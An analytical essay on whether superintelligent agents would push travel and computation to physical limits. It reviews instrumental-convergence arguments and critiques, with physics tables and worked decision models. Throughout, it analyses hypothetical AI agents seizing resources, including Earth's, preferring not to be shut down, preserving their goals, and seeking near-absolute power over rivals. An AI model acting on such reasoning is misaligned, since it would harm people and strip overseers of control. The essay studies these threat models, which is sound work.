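# Whether superintelligent systems would be motivated to approach physical limits of travel and computation

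## The question and the background it needs

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every cognitive task. Many writers expect that such a system, given almost any goal, would spread through space at close to the speed of light and turn matter and energy into computation about as efficiently as physics allows. Suppose engineers build one whose only goal is to compute digits of pi. More hardware can compute more digits, so the system converts the Earth into processors and power plants, collects the light of the Sun, and then launches self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from material at their destination. The probes travel to other stars and later to other galaxies, and build more machines to compute pi wherever they arrive. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the pi goal as an example and describes the likely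 outcome as a sphere of infrastructure, centred on the home planet, that grows until the expansion of the universe puts everything further out beyond reach.

The claim has weaker and stronger versions. Bostrom, a philosopher, describes the sphere as growing at "some fraction of the speed of light" but doesn't specify the fraction. In a stronger version, the system wants to push its technology to the limits of what is physically possible and claim all of the stars as resources. This version appears in *Instrumental Convergence*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence.

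The question concerns the Earth as well as other galaxies, because such a system would first use the matter and energy of the Earth and the Sun. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021), a study of how far a spacefaring civilisation could get, puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the sunlight that falls on the Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, about one part in two billion. A system that had enclosed the Sun could therefore leave the Earth its daylight and lose almost no energy, but it would need a reason to do so, and an agent that cares only about pi has none of its own. Early on, the Earth is all the system has, so sparing it would severely limit what the system could do. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such an agent and "certainly constitute physical resources". The agent could endanger people without hating them, and *If Anyone Builds It* locates the danger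 in indifference.

### Possible, useful, chosen

Discussions of the subject tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether a machine could come near a given limit, which is a matter of physics and engineering. The second is whether coming near it would help the agent, which depends on the agent's goals and the resources required. The third is what the agent would actually do, which depends on all its alternatives, its beliefs and how its designers made it. For example, a probe that travels at 99.9% of light speed may well be possible, but an agent whose goal expires next week would gain nothing from it. An agent that would gain from it might gain more from twice as many slower probes, and so never build the fast one.

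A strategy can help an agent reach its goal without being the best one available. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a traveller who wants to get to San Francisco. Buying a plane ticket for $20,000 would help her get there, compared with doing nothing, but she won't buy it if someone else sells the ticket for $400. Showing that an agent would pursue a strategy therefore requires comparing it with the alternatives. *Instrumental convergence* adds that even a sound argument of this kind is not a forecast, because developers may deliberately build systems with narrow tasks that need few resources.

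### Goals and how an agent chooses

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final goal. Arbital gives the example of aeroplane passengers, nearly all of whom have bought tickets, though hardly any enjoy buying them. Likewise, the pi system doesn't need to want stars for their own sake. It collects them only as long as they help it compute more digits.

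Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, a view he calls the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, we can infer very little about what a system ultimately wants from the fact that it is superintelligent, and any general prediction has to rest on instrumental goals. This makes it important to consider instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom gave the best-known arguments for it.

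These arguments usually treat the agent as an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent assigns every possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility. It estimates how probable each outcome would be under each plan π, and it picks the plan for which the probability-weighted average is highest:

E[U | π] = Σ P(*o* | π) × U(*o*), where the sum runs over all outcomes *o*.

Suppose the pi system can compute N digits for certain if it stays at home, or it can put a thousandth of its resources into probes that have a 1% chance of multiplying the total by 1,000. The expected number of digits if it launches the probes is 0.01 × 1,000N + 0.99 × 0.999N, or about 11N. If utility rises in proportion to the number of digits, the agent launches, although the probes will almost certainly fail. If the goal is instead to compute a million digits, with no value on any digit after that, both plans achieve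 it, and the smallest difference in risk or resources used can decide between them. This second goal is satiable, meaning that a finite amount of resources achieves it fully, or so nearly that more adds almost nothing. The formula is the same in both cases, so whether the agent expands depends on the shape of U. The model's usefulness doesn't depend much on real systems being exact maximisers. Arbital defends it on the grounds that an agent much better than humans at achieving its goals will look to humans as if it maximised.

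An agent's situation matters as well as its goals. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent rivals and settle internal conflicts. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a democratic world republic could be one, but a world government with independent space colonies within reach would not. A singleton can expand at its own pace, whereas an agent with rivals has to consider what they will take if it waits. Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited resource acquisition concerns singletons, and he concedes that competition between superintelligences complicates the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands.

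Most of the arguments also assume technological maturity, the state in which someone has developed nearly every capability that physics permits. This assumption sets aside the weakness of present rockets and computers and makes expansion look as if it would require few resources. Bostrom observes that a technologically mature agent could colonize a large part of the universe by building and launching one successful self-replicating probe. But maturity concerns what an agent can do, and an agent may leave a technology undeveloped because it has no use for it or because it has a high discount rate. The discount rate is the rate at which an agent values a benefit less the later it arrives. If the rate is high, a project whose benefits arrive in a million years is worth almost nothing to the agent today.

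### The limits of speed, energy and computation

No object with mass can reach the speed of light, *c*, which is about 300,000 kilometres per second. The reason is the energy required. An object of mass *m* at speed *v* has the kinetic energy

(γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

The Lorentz factor γ equals 1 for an object at rest and grows without bound as *v* approaches *c*. Clocks on board run slow by the same factor. For one kilogram, *mc*² is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The travel times below ignore the expansion of space and the time spent speeding up and braking.

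| Speed | γ | Kinetic energy, as a multiple of *mc*² | Years to cross a million light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of *c* | 1.005 | 0.005 | 10,000,000 |
| 50% of *c* | 1.155 | 0.155 | 2,000,000 |
| 90% of *c* | 2.29 | 1.29 | 1,111,000 |
| 99% of *c* | 7.09 | 6.09 | 1,010,000 |
| 99.9% of *c* | 22.4 | 21.4 | 1,001,000 |

The table gives only the energy needed to get the craft up to speed. The craft also has to stop at its destination if it is to build anything there, and Ord notes that high speed makes braking much harder and collisions with dust more violent.

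By Einstein's equation E = *mc*², a kilogram of matter can yield at most 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy. Natural processes release far less. According to Ord, stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight, while matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. Converting the Sun's entire mass to energy would match its present output for about 14 trillion years.

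The limit on computation is named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of the background radiation of space. At the lower temperature, converting one kilogram of matter entirely into energy would provide enough for about 3.5 × 10³⁹ erasures. The limit applies only to erasure, so reversible computation, which erases no information, avoids it except for error correction and new memory. Energy is also not the only resource that can be used for erasure. The more general resource is negentropy, which is how far a physical system is from its state of maximum entropy, and it measures how many bits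 an agent can use the system to erase.

Saying that a superintelligence would approach these limits means little without saying how closely. Going from 90% to 99% of light speed takes extra energy of 4.8 times *mc*² and shortens a trip of a million light years by about 101,000 years. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes a further 15.3 times *mc*² and saves about 9,000 years. For energy and computation, the possible gain shrinks as a system nears the limit. A process that releases 5.7% of the mass as energy can be improved by at most a factor of 17.5, and one that releases half of it by at most a factor of two. The last improvements would probably be the hardest there too, although this follows from a formula only for speed. Bostrom makes a similar point about technology in general, that an agent has to weigh the benefit of a better method against what it would take to obtain and use it.

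### Why only part of the universe is within reach

Space is expanding. Gravity holds galaxies and galaxy clusters together, but the distances between clusters are growing, and in the standard model of cosmology that growth is accelerating. The reachable universe is the region that something leaving now at light speed could eventually reach.

Even with unlimited time, light has a limited range, because the space ahead of it keeps expanding. Suppose, as a simplification, that all large distances double every 12 billion years, the rate Ord gives for the far future. In its first 12 billion years, a ray of light crosses a stretch of space that measures 8.7 billion light years today. By then the space still ahead has doubled in length, so over the next 12 billion years the ray covers only half as much by today's measure, 4.3 billion light years, and after that 2.2 billion. However long it travels,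 the sum 8.7 + 4.3 + 2.2 + … never exceeds 17.3 billion light years. For the actual universe, in which matter still affects the expansion, Ord calculates a limit of 16.5 billion light years.

The sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies. Telescopes can in principle see out to 46.4 billion light years, and because volume grows with the cube of the radius, less than 5% of the galaxies in that observable region are reachable. Some of the reachable galaxies are receding faster than light, but a fast enough signal can still catch up with them because the expansion carries it along too. A slower probe has a proportionally smaller range. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* calculates that, because of time dilation, voyages over cosmological distances can last about a human lifetime for those on board, but the horizon still limits where they can go.

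Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Astronomers now disagree about whether it does. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, and its data alone differ from a constant density by only 2.3 standard deviations. Adding supernova observations and the cosmic background radiation raises the difference to between 2.8 and 4.2, according to the Czech news report *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, from Centrum.cz; physicists usually require five to claim a discovery. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse. Other work favours the standard picture. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) describes a result that weakened part of the case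 for change, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports that Phil Wiseman of the University of Southampton and his colleagues rejected a claim that the expansion is already slowing.

How much this matters depends on the size of the change. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and *w* = −1 means the density stays constant. Ord explains that for any lasting value between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only finitely many galaxies are reachable, so a mild weakening would change the figure of 16.5 billion light years but not remove the boundary. Between −1/3 and 0, the boundary would disappear. Below −1, expansion would eventually tear even atoms apart, and an agent would have much less time.

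### The premises

The argument that a superintelligence would approach the physical limits assumes that someone builds an agent that chooses plans by their expected results, and that this agent comes close to technological maturity, including working self-replicating probes. The argument also relies on five other premises.

1. Resources serve almost any goal. For nearly every final goal a superintelligence might have, more matter, energy or computation would help to achieve it.
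2. The agent would never have enough. The benefit of further resources stays above the cost of getting them, right up to the edge of the reachable universe.
3. Speed and efficiency are worth their price. An agent that already travels fast and wastes little still gains more from the next improvement than it pays for it.
4. Competition would force expansion even on the unwilling. Agents with satiable goals would have to expand in order not to lose out to rivals, or else a selection effect would do the work. A selection effect is a pattern that arises because only agents with a certain trait remain in the place observed, whatever most agents want. This premise can replace premise 2 where there are several agents, but it has no force for a singleton that has no rivals within reach.
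5. Nothing outweighs these reasons. Neither the dangers of expanding, nor the difficulty of keeping distant parts of a civilisation together, nor anything else the agent cares about gives it a stronger reason to stay small or to stop early.

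## Whether more resources serve almost any goal

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) contains an early argument for the first premise. Omohundro held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless the designers deliberately work against them. A system that seeks goals has reason to model its own workings and improve itself. As it does so, it expresses its goals precisely as a utility function and tries to behave like the rational agent of economics. Such an agent will nearly always protect its utility function from change, and it will protect itself from harm. Omohundro turns to the drives to acquire resources and use them efficiently only after these steps.

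The argument for acquiring more physical resources is that they have many uses. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the community-written LessWrong Wiki, lists time, space, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), which a system can turn into extra hardware, backups and protection. A system that proves theorems and one that makes paperclips may share no final goal, but both run on hardware that can fail, and both can usually do more with more hardware.

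The same reasoning gives an agent a reason to seek efficiency. If the pi system doubles its energy supply, it can compute twice as many digits. If it halves the energy each digit takes, it gains as much without having to travel. The two gains multiply, so an agent with an open-ended goal like this one has reason to seek both. For a satiable goal, one can substitute for the other. An agent that needs only a million digits needs less energy if its computers improve, so it has less reason to look for more.

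Bostrom kept Omohundro's underlying idea and put it in terms of probability. Certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull that willpower might sometimes resist. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to file one.

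Whether we call resource acquisition a drive or an instrumental reason affects what we expect when the agent's circumstances change. A drive might keep an agent collecting long after collecting had stopped helping, but an instrumental reason lasts only as long as collecting is useful. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which it now has less use for. Resources can also stay useful for longer than one might think. Bostrom imagines an agent that has made the 32 paperclips it wanted and keeps acquiring resources to recheck them. He also argues that an agent that discounts the future need not stop expanding.

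### A region the agent does not care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal case, chiefly to answer people who think that a powerful AI with no interest in humans would leave them alone.

The model divides the universe into *n* regions, each in some state *s*. At every step the agent allocates its pool of resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may change the region's state and may consume or produce resources. Resources can include energy, matter and technology. The model can represent space travel by giving the agent's actions in a distant region no effect until it obtains and spends the resources needed to get there.

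The agent's goal is a sum with one term for each region,

U(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = U₁(*s*₁) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ),

and only the final state counts. The agent picks the feasible plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ has the same value whatever happens there, so anything it does in that region is purely instrumental.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan in a region a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources along the way and never uses up any resources it needs. They first prove that if such a plan needs only resources that would otherwise lie idle, then at least one of the agent's optimal plans harvests something from the region. Other optimal plans may still leave the region alone. Their main theorem is stronger. If the region's resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan harvests something there. The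 agent is indifferent to what happens inside the region, so a plan that harvests it to achieve that better result beats any plan that leaves it alone.

The theorem also extends to an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose the agent can reach 100 units of utility elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the state of the region can make a difference of at most 20 units, every optimal plan still harvests something from the region, because 130 exceeds 100 + 20. If it can make a difference of 40, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may or may not leave the region alone.

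In a toy example called the Bit Universe, every region is a row of *m* places, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns it into an X, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives some regions more weight than others. If a region has no weight, the agent burns everything in it, or everything except a single bit. If the region has some weight, the agent still burns nearly every 0 or turns it into a 1. So even if the agent cares about a region, it may not leave it as it was, and the inhabitants may have wanted some of the 0s.

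However, the result for the region without weight holds only if the other regions together start with at least *m* zeros, so that the agent has as many uses for energy as the region has bits to burn. Suppose the region contains 100 usable bits and only five zeros remain elsewhere. The agent burns five bits to make five changes. It neither gains nor loses by burning the other 95, so the model no longer predicts what it will do with them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", but their general theorems establish only that the agent takes at least one resource-producing action. The agent will take everything if it has enough uses for it, which is the subject of premise 2.

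The model makes acquiring resources look easy in other ways. Spare resources carry over from one step to the next without upkeep, delay does no harm because only the final state counts, and the agent knows all the consequences of its actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no practical system could maximise perfectly, and that the model handles other agents only by assuming that the first agent can predict them. Their definition of a cheap lunch is also stricter than their example of one. Solar panels use energy first and return it later, whereas the definition requires every step to preserve the resources that went in. A probe to another galaxy is a more extreme case, since it uses up its fuel at once and brings a return, if any, after millions of years. The theorems don't cover such an investment, although a patient agent with energy to spare might well make it.

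The model is useful for showing a gap in a common reassurance, asserted by the physicist Frank Tipler, that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, however much energy is available elsewhere, an indifferent agent spares the Earth only if stripping it takes more resources than it yields. They estimate the yield at about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre of land each day, plus some 10⁸ joules per square metre stored in living things. They make the same argument about the hope that AI systems would trade with humans, since an indifferent agent trades as long as trade brings in more than taking by force.

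### Counting the goals that favour more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues asked what most goals would recommend, rather than starting from one goal. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of such arguments, gives a simplified account of their theorem.

The agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward for each state it visits, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

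Power(*s*) = ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × E[V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, V(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent collects from *s* onwards if it acts optimally, and E averages over the rewards the agent might turn out to have. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for just being in *s*, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as *d* approaches 1. Power in this sense is how well an agent could expect to do from *s* across a range of possible goals.

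In plain terms, the theorem is that states with more options have more power for most goals, and that moving towards them is usually optimal. "Most" here means that if you take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles will favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer. Suppose an agent can let someone shut it down, which leads to one final state, or go through a door and settle in any of three others. It cares only about where it ends up, and the four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown is best in six of the 24 possible orders, and going through the door is best in the other 18.

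Both the example and the theorem concern keeping options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with a low discount rate would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

Thorstad shows that much can depend on how one counts states. He imagines that engineers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has seven states in the example above, a dream state comes out best in seven shuffles out of ten, so most agents should go there. If we accept this conclusion, Dreamland is an easy way to make AI systems safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, but this gives up the idea that more states mean more reason to go somewhere. The same difficulty affects resources. Another star makes an enormous number of new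 arrangements of matter possible, but these give the agent useful extra options only if it cares about the differences between them.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffling goals reveals much about real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show what he will do or that he could easily have turned out that way. A count of possible goals can't support a forecast without knowledge of how the agent acquired its goals. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a prediction, though it leaves open what training will produce.

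### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates three claims that the literature often conflates. Goal Realization is the claim that things such as resources would help achieve a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue such things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

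Money helps Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. What someone must give up to gain resources also matters. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He adds that having more options can have drawbacks even when gaining them requires no sacrifice, because they take longer to consider and may arouse resentment in people who have fewer.

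Expecting a superintelligence to approach physical limits also requires assuming that many agents would keep pursuing resources until physics stopped them. This assumption is stronger than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because an agent could ruin humanity with the resources of one planet, stop there and never build a probe. *If Anyone Builds It* links the appeal of an undivided universe to open-ended preferences "that aren't fundamentally satiable", so its forecast depends on the agent having at least one such preference.

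Thorstad's appeal to scruples is in one respect weaker against unlimited expansion than against catastrophe, because using the matter of an uninhabited galaxy, unlike robbing a bank, may harm nobody. An agent that cared about human beings could leave the Earth its sunlight, giving up very little, and still expand in every other direction. Its other values would stop it from expanding only if they counted against expansion itself.

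Gallow also considers the reply that acquiring resources would take a superintelligence much less effort than it takes a human. He objects that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the cost low is assuming something about the agent's desires. This objection is right about costs such as a dislike of change, but less convincing about opportunity costs. For the pi system, the opportunity cost of a probe is the number of digits it could have computed with the same energy, and better technology lowers that number without any new assumption about what the system wants.

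### Desires drawn at random

Gallow tests the inference that a superintelligence would pursue more resources by supposing that we know nothing about what it wants. He assigns each possible world W, a complete way things could turn out, a random number D(W) for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. These numbers all have the same expected value, are equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it, and are independent of one another. Gallow then asks what a rational agent with such desires would choose.

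In a one-off decision between two acts, the answer is that it is equally likely to prefer either. With more acts a bias can appear, because an act's chance of being the best depends on how widely the agent's possible valuations of it vary. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, this spread is proportional to

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent performs act A, and the sum runs over all worlds. An act that is certain to produce one world scores 1, and an act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds scores 0.5. Averaging over many worlds pulls the valuation towards the middle, so an unpredictable act is less often the best of the lot and also less often the worst. The agent is therefore more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The effect can be modest: in Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities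 are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow finds two other biases in decisions made in several stages. The first is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that would make it choose *a*. It changes them only if getting *a* with changed desires is the best of the three possible results, so it keeps them two times out of three. The second bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. If an agent must end up with one of ten prizes and is offered them one at a time, it takes the first only if that is its favourite, and otherwise waits.

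Gallow finds no such bias towards resources, technology, cognitive enhancement or survival. He thinks cognitive enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. A preference for further choices can also lead an agent to risk its life. In a game Gallow describes, the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires that settles on a whole plan in advance will probably play.

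One objection is that none of the decisions Gallow analyses includes an action like acquiring resources, which puts the agent in a better position for what it does later. His result about pairs also compares complete plans, whereas the convergence thesis concerns how most good plans begin. Suppose there are ten possible worlds and one plan that leads to each. The agent can reach two of them immediately but must build a power station before it can reach any of the other eight. As Gallow proves, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair. But each of the ten worlds is also equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so there is an 80% chance that the agent begins by building the power station.

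The objection succeeds because agents can be equally likely to choose any complete plan and still strongly tend towards one first step. The bias Gallow himself describes towards choices that open up further choices also supports it. But this doesn't show that gathering resources is always the better first step. If building the station used up material that eight of the ten plans needed, then by the same arithmetic eight out of ten agents would leave it unbuilt. In Gallow's example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time spent gathering resources delays the milk. And when the results of gathering resources are hard to predict, the bias he describes against leaving things to chance makes an agent less likely to do it. Whether an agent gathers resources therefore depends largely on whether they open up more of the worlds it cares about than they close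 off.

Random desires are also a strange model of goals. A system that wants to compute digits of pi will value a world with 10¹⁵ digits almost the same as one with a few more, but in Gallow's model the value of one world is independent of the value of the next. Dropping this assumption means specifying the agent's goals, and the result could support either side of the argument. More resources may keep serving the goal, as they do for the pi system, or the goal may be complete once the milk arrives. Gallow uses random desires only to test Bostrom's argument fairly, and he recognises that an agent trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else.

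### Agents that could gain nearly absolute power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a related method and finds more support for the thesis. In its model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy produces a "lottery", which assigns a probability to each outcome. A position gives the agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. The agent's utilities are drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome, rules out no pattern of utilities and gives zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally.

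Tarsney proves that if position A offers every lottery that position B does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose A than B. If A also lets the agent take any lottery from B and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, the agent chooses A with probability 1. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power could fit this description, because they make an agent more effective at whatever it sets out to do. Tarsney warns that this requires "quite a bit of idealization". Some goals gain nothing from more energy, and acquiring it always means giving something up.

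These results also bear on what an agent would risk. Suppose it can stay where it is, with expected utility *b*, or try for a more powerful position worth *a*, with a probability *p* of ending up with a bad outcome worth *c*. It takes the gamble if

*p* < (*a* − *b*)/(*a* − *c*).

If an agent expects a value of *b* = 0.5 without seeking more power, *a* = 0.9 if it seeks power and succeeds, and *c* = 0 if it fails, it will accept a risk of failure of up to 44%. An agent that already expects 0.999 and could reach 1 will accept no more than 0.1%, again with *c* = 0. The same increase in power can therefore justify a large risk for one agent and almost none for another.

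Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. For these choices, Tarsney finds that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally probable. A second position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that assigns utility 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position, by eliminating the tenth, and 11/12 in the second. An agent that assigns utility 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest gets 1/9 in the first position and 1/4 in the second. Knowing only that an agent wants power therefore isn't enough to predict which position it would choose.

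The problem largely disappears for an agent that has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most agents would therefore be tempted to seek it, unless they already had very good prospects or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is dangerous, convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do. Tarsney allows that an agent might dislike power for its own sake. But he suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should think it equally likely to be attracted to power, so such agents might on balance still choose more of it.

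How much convergence predicts about a superintelligence depends on the system's situation. Exceeding the best human minds in every cognitive task doesn't by itself give it factories, energy or an advantage over other superintelligences. A singleton comes closest to the case where convergence predicts most, while one of many equally capable systems may be far from it. A system that expected rivals might try to become a singleton before they appeared. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that preventing competitors would be urgent for a young superintelligence, since it doesn't control when they arrive.

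Even for a singleton, the value of more resources depends on which outcomes it cares about. If its final goal concerns only events on the Earth, controlling the Earth may already give it nearly absolute power over every outcome it distinguishes, and controlling more stars would add little beyond security. If it wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible, ruling the Earth gives it almost no power over the outcomes it values most, because these require matter in other galaxies. In that case, Tarsney's argument favours expansion. Overall, the argument strongly supports the claim that many agents with a good chance of taking over would want to do so, but gives weaker support to the claim that they would go on to fill the reachable universe.

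### Evidence from current AI systems

In a few experiments, existing systems have gathered more than they needed. Thorstad cites an agent that Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. The agent had learned to pursue keys as a goal in their own right, so its apparent hoarding is evidence of faulty training rather than of instrumental reasons to gather resources. A more general system may do better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he considers far from the best, about collecting keys without opening chests, it rejected the strategy as inefficient. He also asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on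 moral grounds.

Thorstad takes such answers as a sign that capable systems understand what people want better than the stock examples of misunderstood goals imply. But the system was only answering questions, with nothing to gain or lose, and an agent that understands its instructions perfectly can still have an instrumental reason to gather more than they require. Restraint in a weak system is also poor evidence that a strong one would show restraint. A system that has little chance of acquiring much, and would probably be stopped if it tried, has no reason to try, even if it would want more when it could get it.

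## When an agent would have enough

Even an agent that gains from every additional star will stop collecting them once getting the next one would use up or risk more value than it adds. How soon that happens depends on how the agent's utility rises with its resources.

Let R be the agent's resources, counted in solar systems. The pi system's utility is roughly proportional to R, so its billionth system is worth as much as its first. Other goals have diminishing returns. An agent with utility ln(1 + R) gains from every further system and never reaches a ceiling, but each system adds less than the one before. A satiable goal does have a ceiling. A simple example is

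U(R) = 1 − e^(−R/R₀),

where R₀ sets how quickly utility approaches its maximum of 1. If R₀ is one solar system, one system gives 0.632 and two give 0.865. The table assumes that a galaxy holds 100 billion systems and uses Ord's estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies.

| Resources | Proportional: R | Diminishing returns: ln(1 + R) | Satiable: 1 − e^(−R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1 | 0.69 | 0.632 |
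| Two systems | 2 | 1.10 | 0.865 |
| Ten systems | 10 | 2.40 | 0.99995 |
| Thirty systems | 30 | 3.43 | 0.9999999999999 |
| One galaxy | 10¹¹ | 25.3 | 1 − e^(−10¹¹) |
| All reachable galaxies | 2 × 10²¹ | 49.0 | 1 − e^(−2 × 10²¹) |

An agent with the satiable goal gains almost nothing from a galaxy beyond the first few dozen star systems. Agents with different goals would accept very different gambles. Suppose an agent holds one galaxy securely and can stake all of it on a chance of winning every reachable galaxy. With proportional utility, it accepts if the chance is better than one in 20 billion. With logarithmic utility, it needs a chance of at least 52%. With the satiable goal, it would in practice always refuse, because it accepts only if the chance of losing is smaller than e^(−10¹¹).

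If expansion is free and safe, though, all three agents prefer more to less. A satiable goal also restrains an agent less than the table suggests when the agent risks only a small part of its resources. Suppose the agent with the satiable goal owns 100 systems and can use a thousandth of a system to launch a probe that may win it a galaxy. If the probe fails, utility falls by about 0.001 × e^(−100), and if it succeeds, utility rises by about e^(−100). Both amounts are tiny, but only their ratio matters, so the agent launches if the chance of success is above 0.1%. The threshold would be the same if it owned a single system.

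The ceiling matters when expansion endangers what the agent already has. An agent with 30 systems can gain at most about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ more, so it should refuse any plan with more than about a one-in-ten-trillion chance of losing everything. Whether an agent with a satiable goal expands therefore depends largely on whether expansion could provoke someone or cause a serious failure at home.

### The agent that wanted 32 paperclips

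Bostrom uses the agent that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips to argue that even a goal that seems very limited could lead to unlimited acquisition. The agent can't be quite certain that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification, and each round of checks makes it slightly more certain. Each round adds much less certainty than the last, but the agent keeps checking, and acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

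Bostrom says this holds only if acquiring resources has no relevant downside for the agent, and a very small risk is enough to violate that condition. Suppose the chance of an undetected fault starts at one in a thousand, and each round of checks cuts it by nine tenths. Suppose the expansion needed for each round has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the clips. The sixth round lowers the chance of a fault by nine in a billion, which is more than the risk from expanding. The seventh would lower it by only 0.9 in a billion, which is less than that risk, so the agent stops after six.

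By contrast, using energy and effort wouldn't deter this agent, because it has no other use for them. It would be deterred only by things that make it less likely that the 32 clips exist as specified. A singleton that has already removed every threat may find few of these, and Bostrom's argument is strongest for such an agent. Even then, it is hard to see how a second star would help it inspect 32 small objects. After enough checks, the remaining doubts are ones that all the checks share, such as whether the agent has misunderstood the specification or whether its senses are unreliable. Running the same test on more hardware won't reduce these doubts, although a larger computer might help the agent think about them.

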